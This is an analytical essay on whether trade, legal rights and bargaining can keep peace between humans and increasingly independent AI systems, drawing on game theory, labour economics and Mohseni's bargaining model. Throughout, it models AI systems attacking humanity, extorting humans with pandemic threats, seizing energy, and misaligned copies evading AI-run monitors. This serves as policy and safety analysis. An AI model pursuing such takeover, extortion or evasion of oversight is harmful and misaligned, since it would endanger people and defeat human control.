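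But at a gain of 3 a day, a year of trade is worth about 1,100, more than a fifth of what a successful attack would bring. If the gain falls to 0.3 a day, trade needs 16,667 rounds to match the 5,000 from an attack even without discounting, and *d* must be above 0.99994, or about 0.98 a year, to keep the peace. Suppose each side values next year's gains 5 percent less than this year's. Trade is then worth about 21,000 to each side at 3 a day, so neither attacks, but only about 2,100 at 0.3 a day, so each attacks.

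The discount factor also has to account for the risk that trade will stop. Even a perfectly patient AI system's discount factor would fall below 0.80 a year if the system saw a 25 percent chance each year that its human customers would refuse to deal with it, or that robots would make human work useless to it.

The combined game gives trading partners only their gains from trade, but in the first game leaving each other alone is already worth 3,000. Peace would be easier if they kept that 3,000 as well. Trade would then have to be worth only another 2,000, and *d* would have to be above 0.9985 with a gain of 3 a round, or 0.99985 with a gain of 0.3. This seems a fairer test of the argument, but the result still depends on how large the gains are and how long both sides expect them to last.

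Trading rights can keep a declining side from attacking early, but less reliably than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They think trading rights avoid the problem because trade creates wealth instead of transferring it. In the two-period example, trade worth 15 a period prevented a preventive war only because war and peace were already close in value and the declining side expected the trade to last.

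### Why war remains possible even when trade pays more

If trade is worth more than 5,000 to both sides, an AI system that expects humans to trade does best by trading too. But if it expects humans to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Mutual attack is therefore still an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

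The more valuable trade is, the less each side needs to trust the other. If trade is worth 5,500, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is at least 67 percent likely to do so. That threshold falls to 50 percent if trade is worth 6,000, and to about 17 percent if it is worth 10,000.

Salib and Goldstein recognise that both outcomes are possible. They point out that cooperation has far higher payoffs in their model and that standard criteria for choosing between equilibria favour it. But one of those criteria, which selects the safer choice when each side is unsure about the other, favours trade only above 6,000.

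Another part of the proposal is that law can help humans and AI systems coordinate. If a statute gave AI systems rights, everyone would know what judges, police and companies would probably do. Under the proposal, lawmakers would pass the statute before AI systems become dangerous. Humans would then be giving up labour they could have taken for free, which would show that they are serious.

Granting AI systems rights would be some evidence of human intentions, but weak evidence, because a government that planned to repeal the rights later would lose only a few years of free labour. AI systems would have better evidence if courts repeatedly ruled in their favour when doing so cost powerful companies a lot of money. Humans would also need evidence of what AI systems intend, and good behaviour while humans can still shut them down would not provide much.

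### When trade stops restraining AI

Salib and Goldstein divide AI systems into three groups. Humans can reliably control low-power systems, so giving them rights would do little to prevent a catastrophe. High-power systems could defeat humanity whenever they chose and would gain nothing from trading with it. Salib and Goldstein write that rights make no difference for these systems because "We are dead either way." The proposal is meant for moderate-power systems, which might win a war but could also lose it, or could win with heavy losses.

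They think AI could become extremely capable and remain in the middle group. An AI system could ignore the costs of war only if its weapons were cheap, worked before humans could respond and left valuable resources intact. It would gain nothing from trade only if it faced no shortage that human work could relieve. They base their case for lasting trade on comparative advantage, but admit that human labour might still become worthless to AI. Humans could then sell land and other property, but only until the AI had bought what it wanted.

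The proposal can fail before AI reaches either of these limits. In the combined game, war is costly and trade is profitable, but an AI system with a discount factor of 0.999 still attacks because war is worth 5,000 to it and continued trade is worth 3,000. Salib and Goldstein say the test is whether war has a higher expected value than continued cooperation. By that test, an AI system that needs human work only a little may be nearly as dangerous as one that doesn't need it at all.

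One way to delay this point is to make war less rewarding. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off-switch that works only some of the time, or an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked. If such a system cut the value of a successful attack from 5,000 to 2,500, trade at 3 a round would keep the peace with any discount factor above 0.9988. But most of that protection would come from the threat to chip production rather than from trade.

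### Objections and replies

One worry is that rights would let AI systems gather money, computers and influence until they no longer needed to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderate-power system would almost certainly fight if it had no rights, so in the worst case rights delay a war that would have happened anyway. They accept that the delay could be harmful if the system used its rights to become a high-power one.

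The strength of this reply depends on how likely war would be without rights. Suppose that chance is 40 percent and humans would lose half of such wars, so their chance of defeat is 20 percent. Suppose also that granting rights reduces the chance of war to 25 percent, but the AI is richer by the time war comes, so humans would lose 95 percent of the time. Their chance of defeat then rises to about 24 percent. If war without rights were certain, as it is in the first game, the chance of defeat would be 50 percent without rights, and granting them would roughly halve it.

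To limit the danger, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence, and could require them to report how they use their computers. Courts could fine AI systems for violations, but only if the systems own something. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, since it might do no immediate harm. These duties would be most useful while courts could still make AI systems pay, so regulators would have to catch violations early.

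In the interview, Filan asked whether both sides would fight immediately if they could foresee that AI would stop gaining from trade. Salib agreed that they probably would if that point were near and predictable. He thought the relationship might still last indefinitely, as most relations between countries seem to, and pointed out that the United States could seize Guatemala's resources but buys its coffee instead. But the United States has other reasons for restraint besides trade, and American officials helped overthrow Guatemala's government in 1954 despite the trade between the two countries.

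Salib also suggested that the early years of trade could give humans time to shape what comes later, for example by granting rights only to AI systems that accept slower AI progress. This may be a better argument for the proposal than the one based on an endless game, because trade would have to keep the peace only for a limited time. Both sides would still have to expect something worth waiting for when that time ends.

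Filan also asked why any company would pay to create an AI system that could leave and work for itself. Salib said that companies might stop building such systems or move to a country without AI rights. He suggested that an AI system could instead owe its maker a share of its revenue, perhaps 15 or 20 percent, until investors had received a fixed return. He conceded that this would work like a tax on trade, and could make war the better option if peace had only a slight advantage.

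Another concern is that AI rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that shutdown would be at least as safe and feasible if AIs had rights as it is when the law treats them as objects, since courts already resolve conflicts between people's rights. Salib told Filan that shutdown would remain available as the most severe penalty. An off-switch makes war riskier for the AI, but if humans can use it too freely, the AI has less reason to count on future trade.

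*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AI systems should own the computers they need and their weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a system behaves. It also asks why a superintelligent system would stay loyal once it had these rights. Part of its answer is that the same rights would protect AI systems from each other. This protection gives an AI system a reason to keep the rules only if it has rivals it cannot easily defeat, and the AI systems might agree among themselves on rules that leave humans out.

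The proposal also assumes that courts can make an AI system pay its debts. Thompson's model in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* has no such enforcer, so the AI trades only when trade serves its interests better than theft. A system that could not win a war might still be able to ignore a court order over one vaccine, for instance by moving its money and copies of itself abroad. Contract rights would then give it little extra reason to keep its promises.

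### What the research on trade and war adds

Salib and Goldstein write that scholars generally find that countries are less likely to fight when their economies depend on each other more. They cite work by Oneal and Russett and by Polachek, who are among the leading defenders of that view, and a 1999 review by Barbieri and Schneider that counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This is a fair summary of which side had published more by 1999, but a count gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones. Barbieri's own work had also found more disputes among interdependent countries.

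Later research gives their case mixed support. The study of air freight supports it with better evidence of cause and effect than anything they cite, but Ito's much smaller estimates and the contested findings of Martin and colleagues on trade with other countries count against it.

The main research missing from the proposal is on unequal dependence, such as Peterson's, since the proposal is meant to work as AI becomes stronger. Even Oneal and Russett, who are cited in the proposal, count trade between two countries for almost nothing if one of them hardly needs it.

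Salib and Goldstein also cite Jha's study of Indian port towns and Jha and Shayo's experiment with Israeli voters. The port town study fits their proposal better than the studies of countries do, because Jha credits local institutions for the lasting peace. The experiment fits it less well, because voters changed their minds whether or not they had a stake in the other side's prosperity.

The size of the effect is also a problem. In the combined game, enough trade turns certain war into lasting peace, while the air freight study estimates that each doubling of trade between countries reduces their risk of conflict by about 30 percent. If the risk of war with AI were 10 percent a year, a 30 percent reduction would lower it to 7 percent and raise the chance of avoiding war for ten years from about 35 to 48 percent.

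## What humans and AI systems need from each other

Salib and Goldstein's proposal can keep the peace only while both sides expect to gain from trade, so it matters how much each would lose without the other. The best measure is vulnerability, meaning what each side would still lose after finding substitutes. By that measure, AI systems in 2026 need humans far more than humans need them, but both needs are changing quickly.

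### What AI systems need from humans

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would have to repair power lines, replace worn-out chips and eventually mine the quartz for new ones. Today's AI systems would soon shut down without people. In a 2026 debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that keeping them running takes tens of millions of people, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee agrees. Cotra would like someone to work out the real number.

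In chip factories, machines carry silicon wafers from one tool to the next with hardly any human handling, but people still maintain the tools. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, says that routine inspection, part replacement and calibration still rely heavily on manual work, and that this is a key obstacle to plants that run themselves. Repairing breakdowns is harder to automate because each one may be different. Plant managers spend 40 to 70 percent of their time on unexpected equipment failures, according to SEMI, and a stoppage can cost up to a million dollars an hour.

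Chip companies are trying to automate this work too. Samsung has set up a group to build robots for its plants, and Wang expects maintenance to be the first target (*Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, 2026). Samsung and its rivals SK Hynix and Micron are reportedly developing common charging standards for factory robots (Chen, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance to pave way for unmanned chip fabs*, 2026). Saleem links Samsung's plans to a costly dispute over bonuses, which its workers won (*Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*, 2026). The workers had leverage because the plants could not run without them, and using it gave Samsung another reason to look for a substitute.

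Robots would also need to know what the workers know. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, restarting production could take decades, because thousands of people know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more capable systems could work much of it out by trial and error. Replacing the suppliers would add to the difficulty, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and it buys parts from thousands of other firms.

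Generating electricity takes relatively few people. A large gas-fired power station can run with a few dozen staff, although an American nuclear plant typically employs 500 to 800. Most of the human work is building and repairing the system. Line crews restore power after storms, and workers still wind much of the copper in large transformers by hand. A buyer may wait two years or more for one. Solar panels and batteries need less upkeep, so an AI population could reduce its need for people by switching to them, but it would still need factories to make them and robots to install them.

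Building a large data centre can take thousands of workers at once, and electricians are often the hardest to find. A much smaller staff then replaces failed parts and maintains the cooling. Software already moves work away from a broken machine, so repairs can wait, but the data centre would gradually stop working if no technician ever came. Replacing these workers would take robots that can handle cables and tools in cramped spaces designed for human hands.

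Lee doubts that such robots are close. Humanoid robots can walk and dance, but they struggle to pick up an object without crushing it, and they wear out much sooner than a human body. He expects companies to keep using specialised machines for 95 to 99 percent of a job and to hire a person for the rest. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their control software than by their bodies, in which case better AI would quickly make existing robots more useful. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty.

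AI systems also need someone to own things on their behalf. A data centre's owner has to sign contracts for its land and electricity, and Salib and Goldstein point out that under current law nobody has to honour a contract with an AI system. Lawmakers could end this dependence by passing one law. An AI system could also get around it by finding a few people or a company willing to sign for it, and they might not know they were working for an AI. Ownership therefore gives humans much less leverage over AI than chip production does, as long as the AI can find someone to cooperate.

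AI systems' need for human research is shrinking faster than their other needs from humans. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI has made the most progress in the coding that experiments require. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) reports that AI companies increasingly use AI to write tests and check code as well. It also cites METR's estimates of the longest tasks that AI completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. These estimates rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. By November, METR reported up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

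People still choose most research directions and judge results that are hard to check. A 2026 post from Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30 percent, about twice its author's previous estimate. With full automation, AI systems would no longer need human researchers. They would still need electricians, although better AI researchers might shorten that dependence by finding ways to build better robots sooner.

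### What humans need from AI

Use of AI is spreading faster than reliance on it. In August 2025, about 55 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI, according to a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, but American workers used it for only about 6 percent of their work hours. Programmers rely on it much more. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 47 percent of developers used AI tools daily, and Google's parent company reports that AI generates half of Google's new code.

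At the end of March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Many people seem to have got around the ban. A later version of the study, with more programmers, found a more mixed effect, in which less experienced users wrote more and better code without ChatGPT.

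That happened early in the adoption of AI, and only one service was lost. A failure at a shared supplier can do more damage. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, cut off users of both ChatGPT and Claude for hours. Ordinary software offers the best comparison for what a failure could cost once companies build a tool into everything they do. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the crash cost the largest American companies 5.4 billion dollars, but most computers were working again within about ten days.

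All of these losses were temporary because people still had the skills and staff to work as before. Suppose two firms each have 90 programmers, and AI raises each programmer's output by 50%. The first firm keeps them all, and its output rises from 90 units to 135. The second cuts its staff to 60 and still produces 90. If both lose access to AI, the first firm goes back to 90 immediately. The second drops to 60 and has to hire and train 30 people to get back to 90. If its remaining programmers have also become a fifth slower at working without AI, its output falls to 48.

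Some evidence suggests that both kinds of loss are under way. A study of four Polish medical centres looked at colonoscopies performed without AI, before and after the centres began using AI to spot growths that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4 percent after. The study didn't assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the drop, but it is consistent with doctors losing a skill.

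Staff losses may start with junior workers. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two coauthors found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers since late 2022. Higher interest rates may explain some of this decline. If AI is the main cause, firms that hire no beginners this year will notice the damage only several years later, when they lack experienced staff. Chan and colleagues warn of a similar problem at AI companies, where researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed understanding they need to catch an AI system's errors.

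Most of humanity could manage without AI in 2026, roughly as it did in 2021. It would be poorer, and some firms would be in serious trouble, but farms and power stations would keep running. If everyone who maintains chips, power and data centres stopped work, AI systems would fail. For now, AI systems depend on humans far more than humans depend on them, but humans could use this advantage only if enough of those workers acted together.

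### Whether AI would still gain from human work

Even if AI became better than people at everything, it might still gain from hiring them because of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in something when it gives up less than others do to make it. Suppose an AI system can use one hour of a chip's time either to do research worth 50 dollars or to direct robots that inspect 10 server racks. A person can use an hour either to do research worth 1 dollar or to inspect 2 racks. The AI is 50 times as productive as the person at research but only 5 times as productive at inspection.

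Each inspection costs the AI 5 dollars in lost research but costs the person only 50 cents. A person does two inspections an hour, so the AI should pay up to 10 dollars for an hour of human inspection, and the person gains from any wage above 1 dollar. Noah Smith makes the same argument on Noahpinion with the example of a human doctor who creates 200 dollars of value in an hour of appointments. An AI doctor would create 1,000 dollars, but the same computing power could create 2,000 dollars by doing electrical engineering, so the human should take the appointments.

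Smith's argument requires a limit on the amount of AI that does not also apply to people. He proposes computing power, which human brains and muscles don't use. Critics often object that computing will become too cheap for this limit to matter. He replies that more abundant computing makes society richer and raises demand for AI's best uses, so using AI for anything else remains wasteful.

The inspection example shows when that reply works. If chips become ten times better at research only, each inspection costs the AI 50 dollars, and it would pay a person up to 100 dollars an hour. If they become ten times better at both jobs, the most it would pay stays at 10 dollars. If they improve only at inspection, that limit falls to 1 dollar, and there is nothing left to gain from the trade. Comparative advantage guarantees that people are relatively better at some work, but not that it will pay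 enough to live on.

Salib and Goldstein think peaceful trade depends mainly on which resource AI is short of. AI can copy itself, so it won't be short of time, but it may be short of chips or energy. People don't need AI chips to survive, so an AI system that is short of chips can pay them with things it can easily spare, perhaps including energy. An AI system that is short of energy would compete with people for it. Salib and Goldstein think such a system would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

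Suppose energy is scarce, and each kilowatt-hour lets the AI do research worth 1 dollar. Robots can do the two inspections a person does in an hour with 1 kilowatt-hour, so the AI will pay at most 1 dollar for an hour of human work, which buys 1 kilowatt-hour. Average energy use worldwide is about 21,000 kilowatt-hours per person a year, or roughly 10 for each hour of a 2,000-hour working year. People could still find work, but they couldn't live on the wage, even if nobody attacked them.

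Smith accepts this exception and compares it to the fate of horses. Horses could still pull things after cars arrived, but the city land and human effort used to keep them had become more valuable for other uses. He expects chips to stay scarce for reasons besides energy, because the cost of a chip factory has roughly doubled every four years while energy prices have changed little. He also wants governments to limit how much land and energy data centres use. That would help only while governments can enforce the limit, because a system that could ignore them would have no reason to leave the energy to people.

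It's not clear which shortage matters more in practice. In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company's problem was a shortage of powered buildings to plug its chips into, not a shortage of chips. That may be temporary. But if efforts to automate chip factories succeeded, they would also ease the chip shortage that Smith's argument depends on. AI would need fewer people to make chips, and would have less reason to save chip time by hiring people for other work.

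### Wages after full automation

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what happens to pay if computers can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, without which growth would eventually stall, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed while the economy grows. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy and advancing science, while the arts and hospitality may be supplementary.

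Restrepo shows that AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. If AI did half the bottleneck tasks and people did the other half, the human half would hold back growth, because the number of people is limited. It is therefore better to use some of the growing computing power for the human half as well than to have each side specialise, as comparative advantage might suggest.

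From then on, a wage can't exceed the value of the computing power that would replace the worker. If replacing an accountant for a year took 1,000 chip-hours, and each chip-hour was worth 50 dollars in other uses, nobody would pay the accountant more than 50,000 dollars. In the basic model, the value of a chip-hour settles at a fixed level, so wages stop rising while the economy keeps growing. If AI also speeds up science, each chip-hour becomes more valuable and wages rise with it, but more slowly than total output. In both versions, the share of income that goes to workers falls towards zero.

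To see why this matters for peace, suppose the AI's racks need two inspections for every chip-hour it has, and people supply 100 hours of work a day.

| Chip-hours a day | Research if AI does all inspections | Research with human help, before wages | Share of research that depends on human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4,000 | $5,000 | 20% |
| 1,000 | $40,000 | $41,000 | 2.4% |
| 100,000 | $4,000,000 | $4,001,000 | 0.025% |

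In every row, the AI gains from hiring people, and they can earn up to 10 dollars an hour. But its loss from breaking with them shrinks to almost nothing compared with everything else it has, so trade could continue indefinitely and still give the AI very little reason to keep the peace.

This may be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and one human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would perform roughly 100,000 to 10 million times as many operations as all computers combined. Computing power would have to double about 16 to 23 times to catch up. But AI may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job, in which case the human share would fall much sooner.

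Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than before AI. If they weren't, some workers could set up a zone without AI and earn what they earned before. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for scarce land or energy. But he thinks AI would also expand the supply of these resources, and that people would gain as their owners even if wages fell. That gain depends on people keeping what they own, which is in doubt in a conflict with AI.

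In their reply, *Discussion*, the economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less confident that workers would gain. They point out that materials such as rare earths may limit growth, and that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to avoid paying workers what their work is worth. They also think full automation may take a long time, because chip performance per dollar is improving more slowly than it used to. They note, however, that people may always want human athletes. Such preferences would protect jobs, but they would give an AI system a reason to value people only if the system shared them. Salib and Goldstein suggest that systems trained on human writing might come to prefer human work for some tasks, though they call this speculative.

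Another reply is that the economy may keep inventing new work for people. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, 18 percent of American workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs that did not exist before 1970. Such jobs tend to pay more because they require new and scarce expertise. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that AI could create many more such jobs, but that companies have too little incentive to design it to do so.

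In Restrepo's model, a new task would pay more than his limit on wages until AI learned to do it, so a steady supply of new tasks could keep wages high. This would depend on people learning each new task before AI did. Earlier machines could do only a few things, so people had years to master new work before anyone automated it. An AI system that learned as quickly as people do could take over new work almost immediately. Mohseni accepts that if new tasks for humans kept appearing, AI might never stop depending on people.

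### How to tell whether AI's need is shrinking

Employment is a poor measure of how much AI systems need people. In Restrepo's model, some jobs survive because they aren't worth the computing power it would take to automate them. According to Fortune's (2026) summary, he thinks most human work isn't important enough to replace. People could therefore have plenty of jobs even if AI no longer needed any of them. The share of labour that people do can understate that need. If people did 1 percent of the work in a chip factory and nothing could replace them, the factory would depend on them completely.

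A better measure is what would happen if people stopped working. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three stages that a sector could pass through. The invented numbers below illustrate these stages, with output set at 100 when people and AI work together.

| Stage | Output without humans | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Today, in chips and power | 0 | 95 |
| Adequacy: AI can just manage alone | 5 | 80 |
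| Parity: losing AI hurts more than losing people | 35 | 30 |
| Supremacy: people only get in the way | 105 | 5 |

The first column of numbers shows AI independence, the share of its output that an AI population could still produce without any human contribution. Cotra thinks AI is already close to adequate at AI research, meaning it could do the work without people, and will become adequate at producing chips and power later. It will be hard to notice when AI first becomes adequate in a sector, because nobody will hand over a whole sector to a system that can barely run it.

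Companies could test on a small scale how long a data centre or part of a chip plant keeps working without human help. Strikes provide similar evidence if managers don't fill in for the strikers. Repeating the tests over several years would show whether the time to failure was growing from days to months, and which repairs still needed people.

Cotra also wants someone to estimate regularly how many people AI depends on. An AI system that depended on a million people would need the cooperation of a large part of society, while one that depended on a thousand might get by with a few willing or coerced helpers. Lee would track how many humanoid robots there are, what they cost and how often they break down, while Cotra would count any machine that takes over a human task in making chips or power. Cheap robots that run for years without repair would be a much stronger warning than impressive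 demonstrations.

For research, Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the number of human researchers, how they spend their time, and how much of the budget goes to computing instead of staff. A falling headcount alone could just mean a company was short of money. If progress kept the same pace while headcount and hours spent correcting AI's mistakes both fell, that would be good evidence that AI needed fewer researchers.

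## What humans can secure once AI no longer needs them

Mohseni uses a bargaining model to work out what humans could still get from AI systems if those systems could one day run their own data centres, power stations and chip plants with almost no human help. Mohseni assumes that the two sides reach a peaceful deal, and asks whether it leaves humans better or worse off than they were before AI existed. Most earlier work on bargaining between humans and AI asks whether the two will fight.

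### Why a peaceful deal can leave humans worse off

The disagreement point is what each side ends up with if the two sides fail to agree. In the bargaining model of war, it is what each side expects to get from fighting. But humans could lose a lot without a war, for example if AI systems stopped cooperating with them and outbid them for land and electricity.

Suppose humans earned 100 a year before AI. Humans and AI together can now produce 300, and AI would get 180 if talks failed. The two sides share equally whatever a deal adds to the total.

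| What humans would keep if talks failed | What a deal adds | Humans get | AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 110 | 190 |
| 60 | 60 | 90 | 210 |

If a breakdown would cut humans to 60, they are right to accept 90. Nobody fights and nothing is wasted, yet humans are poorer than before AI, in an economy three times the size. If AI bargained harder and took nine tenths of what the deal adds, humans would get 66.

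A deal of this kind can amount to extortion. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argued for giving AI systems legal rights. A commenter imagined an AI offering not to release a pandemic in return for money. Both sides would prefer the payment to the pandemic, and the AI could demand more five minutes later. Barnett accepted that such things might happen but doubted that they would leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would add so much to the economy. He said he had not fully defended this view. Growth alone does not ensure that humans benefit, since the economy triples in both rows of the table but humans gain in only one.

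### How much AI would pay for human help

In Mohseni's model, humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, such as land, energy and materials. The result depends on AI independence, the share of its output that AI could produce alone, and on two shares of the resources:

- The share humans need is the part of the resources that would make them as well off as they were before AI, when they had everything. AI makes resources more productive in human hands, so this share is below 1. If resources become five times as productive, humans need one fifth, or 0.2.
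- The upkeep share is the part that keeps human workers and institutions going. If humans get less than this, AI loses their help.

Suppose the AI does not care about humans, meaning only that their welfare has no effect on what it chooses. If its independence is 0.6, it can use all the resources to make 60 by itself or 100 with human help. Giving humans 0.3 of the resources in return for their help leaves it with 70, more than the 60 it can make alone. Giving them 0.5 leaves it with 50, so it would rather do without them. The most it will give is 1 minus its independence, or 0.4 here.

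Exchange can therefore keep humans above their earlier position only if

AI independence < 1 − the share humans need.

This assumes that the upkeep share is no larger than the share humans need. If it is larger, it replaces that share in the formula.

| Productivity of resources in human hands, compared with before AI | Share humans need | Limit on AI independence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.5 | 0.5 |
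| 5 times | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 20 times | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The AI's capability does not appear in the formula. An AI that becomes ten times as capable produces ten times as much with or without human help, so the help is worth the same fraction of output as before. Once AI independence reaches 1, no gain in human productivity is enough, because every unit that humans keep is a loss to the AI.

Below the limit, a deal that benefits both sides exists, but humans may not get it. Suppose humans need 0.2 of the resources, the upkeep share is 0.05, and a breakdown would leave them with half their former welfare. An AI with all the bargaining power would give them only that half, even if it could produce nothing without them. Mohseni also computes a path on which AI gains independence and bargaining power together. On that path, humans become worse off than before once AI independence reaches about 0.34,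 although a deal that benefits both sides remains possible until about 0.67.

AI systems competing for human partners would bid until humans got the full value of their contribution, but that value is still limited to 1 minus AI independence. Copies of one model might not bid against each other. Comparative advantage doesn't remove the limit, because it guarantees only that humans add something, and the formula requires them to add more than they need.

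Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted, and Mohseni discusses whether they are a counterexample. Nearly all complex cells contain mitochondria, which supply them with energy and descend from bacteria that once lived independently. But the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to perform their function. In other species, most of the mitochondria's genes have moved into the host's nucleus. Mohseni concludes that the weaker partner survives if the stronger one still needs it or controls its reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. Such control might keep humans alive, but it is not what people who hope for a partnership with AI have in mind.

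### What humans could make AI lose

Humans would also have leverage if they could make the AI lose output in a breakdown. Mohseni measures this loss as a fraction of what the AI could produce with everything working, and the limit on AI independence rises by the same amount. If humans need 0.2 and could destroy 0.1 of the AI's potential output, the limit rises from 0.8 to 0.9. A fully independent AI would leave humans better off than before only if they could make it lose more than 0.2 of that output.

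Suppose humans could always destroy output worth 30. If an AI could produce 100, that is 0.3 of its potential output, which is enough. If its potential output grows to 1,000, the same damage is only 0.03. A weapon that destroys a fixed amount therefore becomes less useful as AI becomes more capable, while a device that disabled half of all advanced chips would stay useful for as long as it worked.

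If talks fail, an AI may also miss out on resources that humans manage to keep. The model initially assumes that the AI would get everything. If humans could defend 0.3 of the land and energy, a fully independent AI would get only 0.7 without a deal, so it would lose nothing by letting them keep their 0.3. So once AI needs nothing from humans and does not care about them, they stay above their old position only if they can defend more than the share needed to match it, or make taking it not worth the effort. Mohseni's assumption that this gets harder as AI becomes more capable seems likely, but the model does not prove it.

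When peace depends on human threats, the AI would be better off if humans did not exist, so it would have a lasting reason to look for a way around those threats.

### How much AI would have to care

Without any leverage, humans can be better off than before AI only if the AI gives weight to their welfare. Mohseni measures alignment as this weight, from 0, where the AI pursues only its own goal, to 1, where it pursues only human welfare.

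Let κ be the AI's capability, the amount of its own goal it could achieve with all the resources. Let *x* be the share humans need, and *b* their welfare before AI, which is about 0.63 on Mohseni's scale. Leaving humans that share costs the AI κ*x* of its own goal. With a weight of α on human welfare and 1 − α on its own goal, the AI gains from doing so only if α*b* is greater than (1 − α)κ*x*. The weight must therefore be at least

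κ*x* / (κ*x* + *b*).

With *x* at 0.2, an AI with a capability of 10 has to put a weight of at least 2 / 2.63, or 0.76, on human welfare. For an AI with a capability of 1,000, the minimum is 200 / 200.63, or 0.997. The first AI has to value a unit of human welfare about three times as much as a unit of its own goal, and the second about 300 times as much. These minimums hold however the two sides bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the required weights rise to 0.84 and 0.998.

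The trend is more informative than the individual figures, which mean little because they depend on the units used to measure human welfare and the AI's goal. If the AI's use for resources keeps growing relative to what humans gain from them, the required weight approaches 1, which is perfect alignment.

An AI might also learn to care about something that merely resembles human welfare, such as people's reported satisfaction. If half of that measure tracks real welfare and the other half never changes, a weight of 0.9 on the measure works like a weight of 0.82 on welfare itself.

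Alignment also has to last as people copy, modify and replace AI systems. Suppose aligned versions leave 20 percent of their resources to humans and misaligned versions leave nothing, so misaligned versions have more to grow with. If monitors catch half of the misaligned versions and confiscate 30 percent of their resources, the average penalty is 15 percent. That is less than the 20 percent that aligned versions give up, so misaligned versions spread. If monitors confiscate 60 percent, the average penalty is 30 percent and misaligned versions die out. But if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned versions multiply. In this example, even with 60 percent confiscation, misaligned versions take over once they make up more than a third of the population.

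This result assumes that versions that keep more resources spread faster. At present, companies decide which systems to copy, and they may choose for other reasons. Mohseni counts a developer's decision to retire a misaligned system as a penalty, so the result still applies, but it's hard to say how often developers would notice misalignment.

### Halting AI development in time

Humans might avoid this by stopping AI development while they still have leverage. In Mohseni's two-period version of the model, they can stop development after the first period and keep the deal they already have, or let AI become more capable and independent and then bargain again.

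Suppose halting AI development leaves humans with 70 and the AI with 30. Continuing would give the two sides 1,000 to divide, but humans expect to get only 50 of it, so they halt. Both sides would have preferred to continue and split the 1,000 into 100 for humans and 900 for the AI, but the AI can't commit to honoring that split once it is stronger. This is the commitment problem again, but here it leads to lost growth instead of war.

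Mohseni solves a numerical example for many combinations of later AI independence and bargaining power. Humans halt wastefully in 65 percent of the combinations if the AI doesn't care about them. The figure rises to 86 percent at an alignment of 0.8, because a fairly well-aligned AI gives humans a better deal in the first period, which leaves them more to protect. It falls to 43 percent at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998. The percentages depend on the numbers Mohseni chose, but the initial rise suggests that a moderate improvement in alignment may not make humans any more willing to continue.

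A device that binds AI to future terms would prevent the waste. It would have to keep working even though the AI might later outthink whoever enforces it, and humans and AI would have to bargain over its terms. Humans would get better terms, and probably a more reliable device, if they built it early.

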